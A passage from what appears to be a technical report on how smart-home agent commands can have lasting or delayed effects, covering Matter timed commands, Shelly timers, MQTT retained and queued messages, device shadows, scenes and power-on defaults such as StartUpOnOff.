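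The newest large study suggests that many households wouldn't come across such a hold while adjusting their settings. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, by Méndez, Meier and colleagues, analysed data from 1,263 ecobee thermostats in California from 2017 to 2025. The largest group, 63.4% of the sample, used only the three factory schedules, Home, Sleep and Away. Their setpoints didn't drift over the nine years or detectably change in response to the pandemic in 2020. The study classified schedules and didn't count holds, so it doesn't show how many thermostats were left on hold. The sample also leans towards newer, larger and wealthier homes and covers only one manufacturer. Méndez and colleagues know of no other manufacturer that shares data from individual thermostats for research, which helps explain why there is no current figure for thermostats in general.

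The energy cost of a forgotten hold is just as uncertain. Resideo, which sells Honeywell Home thermostats, analysed more than 6,000 US users in December 2024. According to its *Honeywell Home Thermostat Users Who Use Scheduling Feature Consistently Can Save*, those who consistently followed the recommended schedule saved an average of 22% on heating and 17% on cooling, or an estimated $204 a year. If a hold wiped out the whole saving, it would cost about $17 a month on average, and more in midwinter. But this is a seller's estimate, and independent results are less favourable. The journalist Quaglia describes a 2022 study of 1,385 households, half of which had smart thermostats. It found no significant difference between the two groups. Christopher Clapp, who co-wrote the study, suspects that easy control leads people to change the temperature more often.

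Neither result isolates the effect of holds, which depends mostly on the temperature held. In winter, a hold at the schedule's daytime temperature wastes heat every night, while one at the night-time temperature uses less energy than the schedule would but makes the house uncomfortable during the day. People are likely to notice a cold house at breakfast, but they can go months without noticing that the house stays warm overnight, because they are asleep.

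Some households use a ready-made IFTTT automation, *Resume Ecobee program at night*, for "when a family member places a temperature hold and forgets to release it". It cancels the running event at the same time every day. With this automation, an indefinite hold from an agent lasts until that night, provided that there is no older hold underneath. But the end condition is stored at IFTTT, not in the thermostat, so it disappears if someone closes the IFTTT account.

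## Timers in the device and commands stored for later delivery

When someone asks an agent to run the bathroom fan for half an hour, the plug that powers the fan may have its own timer to turn it off, or the agent or the hub can send Off when the time is up. Both methods normally stop the fan at the same moment, but the results can differ if the power, the network or the agent fails during that half hour.

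### Matter's timed command

OnWithTimedOff, which turned on a lamp for ten minutes in the motion sensor example, also works on a smart plug that has Matter's Lighting feature. The fan here runs from such a plug. According to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.2 Application Cluster Specification* (2023), the command has three fields:

- OnTime is how long the device stays on, in tenths of a second.
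- OffWaitTime is the length of the guard period, also in tenths of a second.
- OnOffControl contains a single option, AcceptOnlyWhenOn, which makes the device discard the command if it is off.

For a 30-minute run with a 5-minute guard, the agent sends an OnTime of 30 × 60 × 10 = 18,000 and an OffWaitTime of 5 × 60 × 10 = 3,000. Because the limit is 65,534 (about 109 minutes), a two-hour run takes two commands. If the agent sends 65,534 at 18:00 and 54,000 (90 minutes) at 18:30, the fan runs until 20:00.

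When the command arrives, the plug goes through these steps:

1. If AcceptOnlyWhenOn is set and the plug is off, it discards the command.
2. If the plug is off and a guard is running, it stays off. It also compares the guard's remaining time with the new OffWaitTime and keeps the shorter one.
3. Otherwise it turns on, keeps the longer OnTime and stores the new OffWaitTime.

The plug then counts OnTime down. When OnTime reaches zero, the plug turns off and clears OffWaitTime. As with the lamp, the guard starts only if someone turns the device off early. In the next table, someone turns it off early, and a humidity controller then tries to start the fan for 15 minutes.

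| Time | Event | Fan | OnTime | OffWaitTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | The agent sends 18,000 and 3,000 | On | 18,000 | 3,000 |
| 18:12 | Someone sends Off from an app | Off | 0 | 3,000 |
| 18:14 | The humidity controller sends 9,000 and 3,000 | Off | 0 | 1,800 |
| 18:17 | The guard ends | Off | 0 | 0 |
| 18:18 | The humidity controller sends the same command again | On | 9,000 | 3,000 |

The humidity controller fails to start the fan at 18:14 because of the agent's command at 18:00. The rules for OnWithTimedOff include no error for this case, so the controller may receive a success code even though the fan hasn't started. If the controller sends a command only once, when the humidity passes a threshold, the bathroom can stay damp long after the guard has ended.

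The blocked command can also shorten the guard. If the humidity controller had sent an OffWaitTime of 0 at 18:14, the plug would have stored the 0 and ended the guard. The fan would have stayed off, but a second request would have started it.

A plain On command doesn't cancel a running countdown. Someone who presses On at 18:20 to keep the fan going will still find it off at 18:30, unless they send Off and then On. A timed request from an agent can also surprise someone who left the fan on with a plain On, because the fan will now turn off when the timer ends.

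### A countdown for one run and a switch-off time for every run

Some devices also have a stored switch-off time that applies whenever they turn on. Shelly's *Switch* documents both kinds of timer for relays from Shelly, a maker of smart switches. The method Switch.Set turns the relay on or off and takes an optional number of seconds, toggle_after. A call with "on" and 1,800 runs the fan for half an hour, and the timer applies only to that call. Switch.SetConfig can instead turn on auto_off and set auto_off_delay to 1,800. A relay that is off stays off, but from then on it turns itself off half an hour after anyone turns it on, even if they use the wall switch a year later.

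The stored version is useful as a safety limit. In the Home Assistant forum thread *Support for Shelly timers (auto_on/auto_off)*, a user who waters a garden with Shelly relays recommends auto-off timers as protection against too much water. An agent could remove that protection while doing what someone asked. If the limit is 20 minutes and the owner wants an hour of watering during a heatwave, an agent that raises auto_off_delay to 3,600 seconds also raises the limit for every later run, including one in which the hub crashes and leaves a valve open.

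The toggle_after countdown reverses the state the command set and doesn't restore the earlier one. If a freezer's relay is already on and an agent sends "on" with 60 seconds, the freezer loses power a minute later. If a heater is already off and an agent sends "off" with 1,800 seconds, the heater comes on in half an hour. The reply to Switch.Set includes a was_on field, which gives the relay's state before the call, so an agent can notice the mistake in time to correct it.

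Mistakes in the parameters can also leave a run with no set end. In the forum thread *Can't get duration to work*, a user working with Claude had tried to send a Shelly plug a "duration" of 22,000 milliseconds. Someone replied that the parameter is toggle_after and the unit is seconds. Correcting only the name would have produced a run of 22,000 seconds, or just over six hours, instead of 22 seconds. In Matter, the same 22 seconds would be entered as 220, in tenths of a second.

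Door locks have the same pair of timers. In Matter's Door Lock cluster, the AutoRelockTime attribute sets how many seconds after any unlocking the door locks again, and 0 disables this. The optional command UnlockWithTimeout includes a timeout in seconds that applies only to that unlocking. Suppose the relock time is 30 seconds and someone asks an agent to keep the door unlocked for ten minutes while they unload the car. UnlockWithTimeout with a value of 600 does this once. Writing 600 to AutoRelockTime and then unlocking gives the same ten minutes, but the door will also stay unlocked for ten minutes every time someone comes home.

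### What a restart does

A power cut can leave a timed device running indefinitely. Suppose the power fails at 18:10, ten minutes into the fan's half hour, and returns a minute later. Matter requires the plug to save that it was on, but not the 20 minutes remaining. If StartUpOnOff is empty, the fan starts again, and OnTime may have reset to its default of 0, so that no timer will turn the fan off. If StartUpOnOff is set to Off, the fan stays off.

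A restart after a software update is riskier, because StartUpOnOff doesn't apply to it and can't keep the fan off. A maker could save the remaining time, but the standard's reference code gives no indication that this is usual. Pigweed's *Make the timing inside on-off server cluster more accurate* records a change to that code, which counts down with a software timer on the device.

The stored times should survive a restart. Shelly's auto-off values are part of the relay's configuration, along with its power-on state, and AutoRelockTime falls under Matter's general rule for configuration data. The power cut in the bench test will show whether a running toggle_after or relock countdown also survives. For a lock, the tester should take out the batteries during the countdown. The test should also show whether auto-off starts counting when the relay comes on by itself after a power cut. Firmware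 2.2.0, which Shelly dates to 11 November 2026, lets a relay wait up to ten minutes before it applies its power-on state, so the tester should allow for that delay before checking.

### A timer in the device or "off" from the agent

The table compares three ways to stop the fan at 18:30. In each case, the fan starts at 18:00 and the agent reaches the plug through the hub.

| What goes wrong | OnWithTimedOff in the plug | Off from a hub automation | Off from the agent |
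|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | Off at 18:30 | Off at 18:30 | Stays on |
| The hub stops | Off at 18:30 | Stays on | Stays on |
| The home network stops | Off at 18:30 | Stays on | Stays on |
| The plug loses power for a minute | May stay on | Off at 18:30 | Off at 18:30 |
| Someone turns the fan off and on again at 18:20 | Stays on, as that person probably wants | Off at 18:30 | Off at 18:30 |

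If the agent or the hub fails to send Off, the device stays on. That hardly matters for a fan, but it does for a heater or a garden valve. The plug's own timer depends on fewer parts, though a power cut can disrupt it. For a heater, it makes sense to use the timer and have the hub check afterwards that the heater is off.

In the Home Assistant forum thread *Shelly Integration*, a user asked for access to the device's toggle_after timer because it was "set-and-forget", whereas an automation has to handle events such as a hub restart. Hubs don't always offer the device's timer, though. In *VTM30-SN Firmware*, a thread about a Matter wall switch, a user wrote a script to send OnWithTimedOff from Home Assistant. The switch counted down but didn't show its usual animation, so nobody standing next to it could tell that a timer was running.

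Agents have also been less reliable at scheduling actions than at acting immediately. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models in a simulated home based on Matter. GPT-5.1 completed 86% of feasible requests for direct control, but only 60% of feasible requests to act later, such as turning off the lights and the humidifier in ten minutes. GPT-4.1 completed 84% and 50%.

Part of the reason was missing feedback. When a direct command failed, the agent received an error and could try again, and this happened in over 40% of the successful direct-control runs that the study analysed. The scheduling tool confirmed only that it had stored the commands, so if one failed later, the agent received no error. In a further test, the simulator immediately reported failed scheduled commands to GPT-4.1, and the model then recovered in 55% to 67% of cases, depending on the type of request.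 Today's models are much stronger and would probably make fewer scheduling mistakes, but they still can't respond to errors they don't receive, so the agent or the hub still needs to check the device at 18:31.

### Commands that wait for an offline device

A command can also take effect late because the device is offline when someone sends it. Many devices receive commands over MQTT. *PASSION* (2023), a paper on access control for connected devices, describes MQTT as a lightweight protocol for unreliable networks. The sender publishes a message under a topic, a name such as "garage/door/set", and a server called a broker passes the message to every device subscribed to that topic.

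Suppose a garage door's controller loses its Wi-Fi at 14:00. At 14:05 the owner is standing outside and asks an agent to open the door. The agent publishes "open", nothing happens, and the owner walks in through the front door. The Wi-Fi returns at 22:00. What the door does then depends on how the agent sent the message and how the controller had connected:

- **Ordinary message, lowest delivery level:** by default the broker doesn't keep it for an absent device, and the door stays closed.
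- **Higher delivery level, with a persistent session:** the broker queues the message and delivers it at 22:00. The door opens once, with nobody there.
- **The same, with a session limit of four hours:** the broker deletes the session and its queue at 18:00, so the door stays closed. If the Wi-Fi had returned at 17:00, the door would have opened.
- **The same, with a message expiry of 60 seconds:** the message expires at 14:06, and the door stays closed.
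- **Retained message:** the broker stores "open" as the topic's current message and sends it when the controller subscribes at 22:00. The door opens, and the message stays on the broker.

By default, Mosquitto, a widely used broker, queues up to 1,000 messages for each absent client and never removes that client's session, according to its manual. OASIS's *MQTT Version 5.0* (2019) includes message expiry, but the sender has to set it. Otherwise, as HiveMQ explains, a broker must hold the message indefinitely for a disconnected subscriber. The four-hour limit comes from an Alibaba Cloud example and applies to the device's whole session, so an agent that publishes a message may not know about it.

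A retained message is the hardest to remove. Each topic holds only one, which stays until another retained message replaces it, and every new subscriber receives it immediately (EMQX, 2020). The garage door could open again whenever the controller resubscribes, for example after the router restarts. A non-retained "close" shuts the door but leaves the retained "open" in place. Publishing an empty retained message to the same topic deletes it. Restarting the broker may also delete it, because Mosquitto keeps messages only in memory by default, but many installations save them to disk.

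The MQTT command "on,1800" turns a Shelly relay on for half an hour. If an agent publishes it as a retained message, the relay could turn on for another half hour every time it reconnects. The firmware can prevent this by ignoring retained messages, which the broker marks when it sends them to a new subscriber. The broker does not mark queued messages this way.

Retained messages are useful for sensor readings, because a new subscriber gets the latest temperature without waiting for the next one. An "open" command to a door, however, is useful only for a minute or so, while someone is standing there. VerneMQ's *On the MQTT 5.0 Message Expiry Interval* (2019) illustrates expiry with a New Year's greeting that disappears if the recipient doesn't come online within 40 seconds. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial equipment, requires publishers that use MQTT 5.0 to set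 an expiry on their retained messages. A tool that lets an agent publish commands could likewise add a short expiry to each one and leave out the retain flag.

Device shadows produce a similar delay without a queue. A shadow is a copy of the device's state in a cloud service, such as Amazon's AWS IoT, with separate entries for the desired state and the state the device last reported. Suppose an agent writes "open" as the desired state at 14:05, while a door's controller is offline. When the controller reconnects at 22:00, it opens the door because the two entries differ. If ten commands arrived while it was offline, it receives only their final result, whereas a queue could deliver all ten. If the owner then closes the door by hand, the desired state may still be "open". The door could then open again at the next connection unless the controller or the app updates that entry.

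### Classes of the calls

| Call | What ends the effect | Class |
|---|---|---|
| OnWithTimedOff, 30 minutes | 30 minutes pass, or someone sends Off | Self-ending |
| Off during that run, with a 5-minute guard | 5 minutes pass, or someone sends On | Self-ending |
| Shelly "on" with toggle_after, relay off before | The time in the call passes | Self-ending |
| Shelly "off" with toggle_after, relay already off | The next command after the relay comes on | Dormant |
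| Changing Shelly's auto_off_delay | Someone changes it back | Dormant |
| UnlockWithTimeout | The time in the call passes | Self-ending |
| Changing AutoRelockTime | Someone changes it back | Dormant |
| "Open" in a queue | Delivery, or an expiry if there is one | Dormant |
| "Open" as a retained message | Someone replaces or deletes it, or it expires | Dormant |
| "Open" as the desired state in a shadow | Someone changes the desired state | Dormant |

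OnWithTimedOff isn't state-only, because its countdown keeps running even if the device later receives a plain On. If the agent instead sends On and plans to send Off later, On is state-only for the device, and the pending Off is a dormant effect in the agent's own software.

### Messages from senders who have lost access

A stored message can take effect after its sender has lost the right to send it. In *Sneak into Your Room*, Jia, Xing and colleagues (2019) found cases in which a cloud service for commercial devices refused new commands from a former user but still delivered one it had accepted earlier, even after the device had a new owner. The committee responsible for MQTT replied that accepting one type of stored message also grants permission to deliver it later. Jia and colleagues disagreed and recommended that devices never accept messages from previous users.

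According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-12546* (2019), versions 1.0 to 1.5.5 of the Mosquitto broker kept delivering retained messages to new subscribers after the publisher had lost access to the topic. The current manual describes a setting, on by default, that makes the broker recheck the publisher's rights before sending a retained message.

This check may not help when an agent sent the command through a hub. If the hub publishes all its commands under one account, the broker treats the agent's "open" as the hub's message. When the owner removes the agent, the hub still has access to the topic, so the message passes the check and the door can open.

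## Storing a scene and recalling one

A scene is a set of device values that someone saves and later restores together, such as the lamp settings for watching a film. Saving a scene changes nothing in the room at the time, but if a wall button recalls that scene, saving new values changes what the button does, and nobody will notice until someone next presses it.

### What the scene table holds

In Matter, each lamp keeps its own part of every scene in a scene table. Matter.js lists the fields of an entry:

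- The group identifier stands for a group of devices that can receive one message together. A value of 0 means no group.
- The scene identifier is a number up to 254 and is unique within the group.
- The scene name has at most 16 characters, and some devices don't store it.
- The transition time is how long the change takes, in milliseconds.
- The extension fields are the saved attribute values.

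A device finds an entry by its two identifiers, not by its name, and the same identifiers can stand for different settings on different devices. In the *Matter Scenes Quick Start Guide*, a tutorial from the chip maker Silicon Labs, a single message recalling scene 1 for a group turns one lamp blue and another red, because each lamp has a different color stored for that scene. Someone has to read the table of every lamp in a room to know what a scene does there.

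The scene table can hold only attributes that are marked for scenes in their definitions. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's Matter 1.3 specification marks a lamp's on/off state, brightness and several colour attributes this way, but not StartUpOnOff or OnLevel. Recalling a lamp scene therefore can't change either of those settings.

The table holds at least 16 scenes, shared among all the fabrics a lamp belongs to. A fabric is a set of devices and controllers under one administrator, such as a hub and everything connected to it. The specification limits each fabric to less than half of the table, which would be seven scenes out of 16, although Silicon Labs puts the limit at eight. Once a fabric reaches its limit, commands to create a scene return an error, but commands to overwrite one still work. An agent that saves a new scene every evening could fill the fabric's share in about a week,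 and the owner's next attempt to add a scene would fail.

Two fabrics can use the same identifiers without affecting each other's scenes. An agent working through one hub can't overwrite scenes that another hub has saved on the same lamp, but it can overwrite any that its own hub has saved. This separation may not protect scenes on the Joint Fabric in Matter 1.6. The Matter Handbook describes it as a single fabric that several controllers administer together, so they would presumably share one set of scenes.

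### The scene commands

Recalling a scene needs only the Operate privilege, while the commands that change the scene table need Manage, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's cluster file.

- **AddScene** writes a complete entry from values in the message, whatever the lamp is doing at the time. If the identifiers are already in use, the new entry replaces the old one.
- **StoreScene** takes only a group and a scene identifier, and saves the device's current values under them.
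- **CopyScene**, which is optional for makers, copies one scene or a whole group's scenes to other identifiers and replaces whatever is there. If space runs out partway, the scenes already copied remain.
- **RecallScene** applies the saved values to the device. Attributes that the entry leaves out stay as they are.
- **RemoveScene** deletes one entry, and RemoveAllScenes deletes all of a group's entries.

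Some commands delete scenes even though their names don't mention scenes. RemoveGroup takes a lamp out of a group and deletes that group's scenes from the lamp. RemoveAllGroups deletes every scene except those with group identifier 0. An agent asked to tidy up old groups could therefore disable a wall button, and putting the lamp back in the group wouldn't restore the scenes.

If the requested scene's identifiers are already in use, StoreScene replaces the saved values but keeps the name and transition time, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's specification. Matter.js summarises the command as one that "will create a new entry for the requested scene", so a developer who bases a tool description on that summary would leave out the overwriting.

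The examples in Silicon Labs' tutorial conflict in this way. One command adds a scene named "Off" to a lamp as scene 2 of group 1. A later command, which demonstrates StoreScene, saves the same lamp's current state under the same scene and group numbers. Under the specification's rule, running the second command while the lamp is lit leaves a scene named "Off" that turns the lamp on.

### How an agent can overwrite "Film"

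Suppose a wall button recalls the owner's "Film" scene, stored as scene 5 of group 1, which dims the living-room lamp to 20% over four seconds. While the lamp is at 100%, someone asks an agent to remember this setting for reading. The agent sends StoreScene with group 1 and scene 5 without checking whether that scene is already in use.

| Field in the lamp's table | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
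| Group and scene identifiers | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 |
| Name | Film | Film |
| Transition time | 4,000 ms | 4,000 ms |
| OnOff | True | True |
| CurrentLevel (1 to 254) | 51, or about 20% | 254, or 100% |

The lamp returns a success code and stays at 100%. The next evening someone starts a film and presses the button, and the lamp goes to 100%. The button hasn't changed and still asks for scene 5 of group 1. (A developer in the forum thread *Scenes Cluster Client on Matter Remote Controller* describes a remote of this kind, on which a press should recall a scene by its number.)

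The cluster's attributes don't show what happened. One counts the scenes a fabric has saved, but overwriting a scene doesn't change the count. Matter 1.3 had an optional attribute, LastConfiguredBy, which identified the last controller to change the table. The 1.5.1 definition in Matter.js no longer lists it, and in any case it would have identified the hub, not the agent.

The lamp keeps no copy of the old brightness. To make the change reversible, the agent has to send ViewScene before storing the new scene and save the response, which contains the name, transition time and attribute values. AddScene can then restore the whole entry without changing the lamp's current light. If nobody saved the response, someone has to dim the lamp to the level they remember and store the scene again. The agent could have avoided overwriting the scene by sending GetSceneMembership, which lists the scene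 identifiers in use for a group, and picking a free one.

The mistake is harder to trace when it affects several lamps. If the agent sends StoreScene to the whole group in one message, each lamp that receives it overwrites its own settings for "Film" without sending a response. The agent then has to query every lamp to find out which ones changed.

### When a recall has a lasting effect

Recalling a scene on a lamp is normally state-only, because the next brightness or colour command replaces the result. The change can take up to 16 hours and 40 minutes, since RecallScene accepts a transition time of up to 60,000,000 milliseconds. Mistakes with units are likely here too, because 18,000 means half an hour in OnWithTimedOff but 18 seconds in RecallScene. Some lamps can also save whether a colour loop is active, so recalling a scene can start a cycle of colours that continues after the transition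 ends.

Recalling a scene on a thermostat could have a greater effect if it changed the operating mode as well as the temperature. A Matter scene can include the operating mode only if the thermostat has a scene table, the Matter version it follows marks that attribute for use in scenes, and the table's format can hold the value.

SystemMode, which selects heating, cooling or off, is a small number and would fit. Suppose it has the mark on a particular thermostat, and the owner saved an "Away" scene in July with the system off. If an agent recalls "Away" for a weekend in November, the heating goes off. The schedule can still change the setpoint, but the heating stays off until someone changes the mode back. The recall could also cancel a hold the owner had set, because a Matter hold with no duration ends when the system mode changes.

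A recall is less likely to change which schedule runs. The thermostat identifies its active preset and active schedule by handles, which are byte strings. The value fields that Matter.js lists for scenes hold only whole numbers, and the Connectivity Standards Alliance's conversion rules cover true-or-false values, bitmaps and integers but not strings. Even if a thermostat's definition marks these attributes for scenes, the standard format has no suitable field for them. A maker may have added its own way to save them, so a tester should store a scene under one schedule, switch to another, recall the scene and read ActiveScheduleHandle.

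### The global scene

The OffWithEffect command fades a lamp to dark and can also save the lamp's settings as the global scene, which Matter keeps under group 0 and scene 0. The specification introduces this scene as "stored when the devices are turned off", but its procedure for the plain Off command doesn't include saving it. OffWithEffect saves the current settings only if the GlobalSceneControl attribute is true, and then sets the attribute to false, so a second OffWithEffect doesn't replace the saved settings with those of a dark lamp.

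The OnWithRecallGlobalScene command restores the settings. It works only while the GlobalSceneControl attribute is false; otherwise the lamp discards it. Any command that turns the lamp on, including this one, sets the attribute back to true. In the table, the lamp starts at 30% with GlobalSceneControl true.

| Time | Command | Lamp afterwards | GlobalSceneControl | Saved brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
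| 22:00 | OffWithEffect | Off | False | 30% |
| 22:01 | OffWithEffect | Off | False | 30% |
| 07:00 | OnWithRecallGlobalScene | 30% | True | 30% |
| 08:00 | Off | Off | True | 30% |
| 18:00 | OnWithRecallGlobalScene | Off | True | 30% |

The lamp stays dark at 18:00 because the plain Off command at 08:00 left GlobalSceneControl true. If a wall button sends OnWithRecallGlobalScene, it can't turn the lamp back on after an agent uses plain Off. The button works again only after someone turns the lamp on another way and then off with OffWithEffect. Using OffWithEffect at 08:00 would have kept the button working, but it would also have overwritten the saved settings.

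A plain On command sent after OffWithEffect also stops OnWithRecallGlobalScene from restoring the saved settings. OnWithRecallGlobalScene works again only after another OffWithEffect, which overwrites the saved settings with new ones. A power cut may have the same result, because GlobalSceneControl is not marked non-volatile and defaults to true.

### Scenes in the hub

In many homes, scenes are stored on the hub instead of the lamps. According to the Matter Handbook, the Connectivity Standards Alliance's Matter specification already covered scenes in version 1.2 in October 2023, but makers could not certify them until version 1.4.2 in August 2025. Most users create scenes in their ecosystem's app, and these scenes can also include devices that don't use Matter, according to the Alliance's *Matter 1.4.2*. When someone recalls one of these scenes, the hub sends commands to each device.

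Home Assistant's scene editor saves scenes in the hub's configuration, where they survive a restart. The action scene.create instead makes a temporary scene, either from values in the call or from a snapshot of the devices' current states. The temporary scene disappears when the hub restarts or someone reloads its scenes. An agent that calls scene.create again with the same identifier overwrites the earlier temporary scene. It can't overwrite a saved scene this way, but it can with Matter's StoreScene.

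Temporary scenes suit an agent that flashes the lights for a doorbell and then restores them. If the hub restarts in between, the scene is lost and the agent can't restore the lights from it. A dashboard button that recalls a temporary scene also stops working after a restart. A scene stored in a lamp's own table should survive both a hub restart and a power cut, since Silicon Labs describes the table as using flash memory.

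For some requests, an agent doesn't need to store anything. Home Assistant's scene.apply action sets several devices to the values given in the call without creating a scene. An agent asked to "make it cosy in here" can use it to dim three lamps at once.

A hub's scenes can store values other than whole numbers, including the name of a thermostat's preset. Recalling such a scene can therefore change the preset even where a Matter scene couldn't. If the hub controls the thermostat through holds, as it can with an ecobee, the recall may also create a hold. Whoever allows an agent to recall a hub scene should check every device in it, because a scene named "Movie night" may include a thermostat as well as lamps.

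### Classes of the calls

| Call | What ends the effect | Class |
|---|---|---|
| AddScene, StoreScene or CopyScene, unused identifiers | Someone removes or replaces the scene | Dormant |
| The same commands, identifiers in use | Someone writes the old entry back | Dormant |
| RemoveScene, or RemoveGroup for a group with scenes | Someone adds the scenes again | Dormant |
| RecallScene on a lamp, brightness only | The next brightness or on/off command | State-only |
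| RecallScene that changes a thermostat's mode | Someone changes the mode | Open-ended |
| OffWithEffect, the darkness | The next On | State-only |
| OffWithEffect, the saved global scene | Someone replaces or removes the scene | Dormant |
| Home Assistant scene.create | A hub restart, a reload or deletion | Dormant |
| Saving a scene in Home Assistant's editor | Someone edits or deletes it | Dormant |
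| Home Assistant scene.apply on lamps | The next command to each lamp | State-only |

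## Power-on behaviour and other stored defaults

Unlike a stored scene, which has no effect until someone recalls it, a stored default is applied by the device itself whenever power returns, someone turns the device on or a thermostat measures the temperature. An agent can change the default with one write, and the people affected may not know the setting exists.

### The four values of StartUpOnOff

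The StartUpOnOff attribute stores settings such as "turn on whenever power returns". The table shows what a lamp does after a power cut under the Connectivity Standards Alliance's definition.

| StartUpOnOff | If the lamp was on | If the lamp was off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Off) | Off | Off |
| 1 (On) | On | On |
| 2 (Toggle) | Off | On |
| Null | On | Off |

After a restart for a software update, the lamp behaves as in the null row, whatever the attribute contains.

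With Toggle, the state after each restart determines the state after the next. If a lamp is on and the power fails twice in a night, the lamp will be off when power first returns and on when it returns again.

The standard leaves the factory value to the manufacturer, so an agent can't undo a change by assuming a common default. It has to read the old value before writing a new one. These rules should also hold for the newest devices, because Matterbridge's *Matter 1.6.0* lists no change to the On/Off cluster since version 1.5.1.

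Other makers number the same choices differently. The SmartThings forum's *FAQ* on smart plugs and power cuts quotes the manual for a Zooz plug, where 0 means restore the previous state, 1 means off and 2 means on. If an agent learns from that manual that 1 means off and then writes 1 to a Matter plug, the plug will turn on after every power cut.

### Philips Hue lamps after a power cut

For years, Philips Hue smart lamps came on at full brightness when power returned, even if they had been off. In *Philips finally fixes the single most annoying thing about Hue lights*, Lovejoy describes a power cut at about 3 a.m. When the power returned a few minutes later, lights came on throughout his house, and the ones in his bedroom woke him.

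Signify, which makes Philips Hue lamps, added a power-on setting in December 2018 but kept the old behaviour as the default. According to MacRumors' *Philips Hue Bulbs Can Now Remain Off Following a Power Outage* (2018), owners had to change the setting separately for each lamp, and some early colour lamps could still flash white before going dark.

Makers chose that default so that an ordinary wall switch would work even when the home's controller didn't, according to a post in the forum thread *SYLVANIA LIGHTIFY by Osram Turns On After a Power Blip*. Turning off such a switch cuts the power to a smart bulb, so the bulb goes through a short power cut each time someone uses the switch. If someone asks an agent to stop the lights from coming on after power cuts, and the agent writes Off to StartUpOnOff, guests will no longer be able to turn on the lights at the wall switch.

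The same thread describes an app that detects power cuts with a "canary" bulb that nobody ever turns on. If the canary is lit, the app registers a power cut and turns off the other lights that have come on. If an agent sets the canary to stay dark when power returns, the app can no longer detect power cuts, and any bulbs that still start up lit will stay on.

"Go back to how it was" is also ambiguous. A post in *How to set up Power-on behaviour for my lights?*, a thread about the app Hue Essentials, distinguishes two options. "Return to previous state" leaves a lamp off if it was off before the power cut. "Switch on to previous state" always turns the lamp on, with its earlier colour and brightness. An agent that picks the second option for a bedroom recreates Lovejoy's problem.

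Some lamps also don't always follow their power-on setting. Commenters on the MacRumors article found that a Hue lamp set to restore its previous state came on at full brightness after two or three quick power cuts. One found that waiting 15 to 20 seconds between cuts avoided this. Power can flicker several times before it stays on, so a bench test should include a few rapid cuts as well as a single long one.

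A hub may not show the power-on setting. In *Legrand and Philips HUE lamps after power loss*, on the switch maker Legrand's forum, Fred reported that his Hue lamps had all come on at full brightness after a power cut. Legrand's app had no setting for this, but he found that he could connect the lamps to the Hue Bluetooth app at the same time and change it there. Anyone looking for leftover settings in that home would have to check both apps.

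### A heater, a freezer and the same plug

If a plug turns on at 3 a.m. when power returns, a lamp connected to it may wake someone, but a heater could start a fire if it is next to a curtain or has clothes drying on it. The City of Arlington passes on advice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) never to leave a heater running unattended or while asleep. A heater that the plug turns on when power returns may run unattended while people are asleep.

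One smart plug manual, ManualsLib's *Special notes on the smart plug*, warns of a risk of injury because all of the system's plugs turn on after a power cut and supply power to whatever is connected. The central unit is generally back online after 30 to 90 seconds. The manual lists electric heaters, irons and hair dryers among the unsuitable appliances.

Some owners do connect heaters to smart plugs. In the TP-Link forum thread *Default state of plugs*, a user reported finding that a smart plug had turned on an electric heater, and asked how to make the plug default to off. The user didn't know why the plug had turned on, so a power-on setting may not have been responsible.

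Regulators take heaters that start by themselves seriously. CPSC's *Atomi Recalls Smart Heaters Due to Fire and Burn Hazards* (2024) covers about 99,400 heaters in the United States that could turn on without user input. The notice doesn't attribute this to power-on defaults or indicate how often those defaults cause problems.

Off is unsafe for some plugs. If a freezer's plug has StartUpOnOff set to Off, a one-minute power cut while the owner is on holiday can spoil all the food inside. Starting at the wrong moment can also be a problem. In *Smart Plug Default Behavior at powerup*, a thread on the Emporia Energy forum, a user turned a plug off in the app, moved it to the garage and connected a freezer, which started immediately. The user had wanted it to stay off because restarting a compressor without a pause can be bad for it.

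The right power-on setting depends on the appliance, which the plug usually can't identify. A correct setting can also become wrong without another command. If an agent sets the power-on behaviour to On for a freezer in July and someone moves the plug to a heater in November, the heater will start after the next power cut.

### When an ordinary "on" matters after a power cut

If StartUpOnOff is null, even a plain On command affects what happens after a power cut. Suppose someone asks an agent to turn on a heater through a plug with this setting, and the agent does so at 20:00. The power fails at 20:30, and the household goes to bed. When power returns at 03:00, the heater starts again.

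Nobody could have prevented this from an app during the power cut, because a plug without power can't receive Off. Someone would have had to unplug the heater or press its own switch. If the agent sends Off at 22:00 and gets an error, it has to try again once the plug is back on the network, and the heater runs from when the power returns until Off gets through.

On remains state-only even so, because the next Off that reaches the plug also replaces the state that the plug would restore.

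A state-only command can still be dangerous, and a rule for heaters must allow for this. An owner can write Off to StartUpOnOff once, when setting up the plug. After that, a power cut ends any heating an agent has started, and someone has to ask for it again.

Toggle is a poor StartUpOnOff setting for a heater. If an agent turns the heater off at bedtime and the power fails overnight, the heater comes on when the power returns. Off is still a state-only command here, but its record should include the StartUpOnOff value, because that value determines whether the heater stays off after a power cut.

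### Brightness, colour and fading

StartUpCurrentLevel sets a lamp's brightness at power-on, just as StartUpOnOff sets whether it is on or off. A value of 0 selects the lamp's minimum brightness, null restores the previous brightness, and any other value sets that level. According to Matter.js, the exception for software updates applies here too. Matter's Color Control cluster has a corresponding attribute for colour temperature, StartUpColorTemperatureMireds. Hue lamps have a "Custom" option that lets the owner choose a colour and a brightness, according to Ausdroid.

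The attributes for switching and brightness work separately, so a new brightness setting may not be visible until the power has been cut and someone has then turned the lamp on. Suppose a nursery lamp is off, with its brightness at 5%. StartUpOnOff is null, and an agent has set StartUpCurrentLevel to 254 (100%). After a power cut at 02:00, the lamp stays dark, as the parents would want, but its stored brightness is now 100%. When a parent turns it on at 04:00, it should light up at full brightness.

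Setting OnLevel, which fixes the brightness at switch-on, would prevent that. If OnLevel is 51, the nursery lamp comes on at 20% every time, whatever brightness anyone chose before. So an agent asked to "turn the lamp on at 20%" shouldn't use OnLevel, since the person probably meant only this once.

A fade can leave a similar setting behind. Someone asks for the bedroom lamp to brighten over half an hour. The agent writes 18,000 tenths of a second to OnTransitionTime and sends On. The fade works, but the lamp now takes half an hour to go from minimum to full brightness every time it receives a plain On. Someone who turns it on that evening may think it is broken. A brightness command such as MoveToLevelWithOnOff has its own transition time, which applies only to that command.

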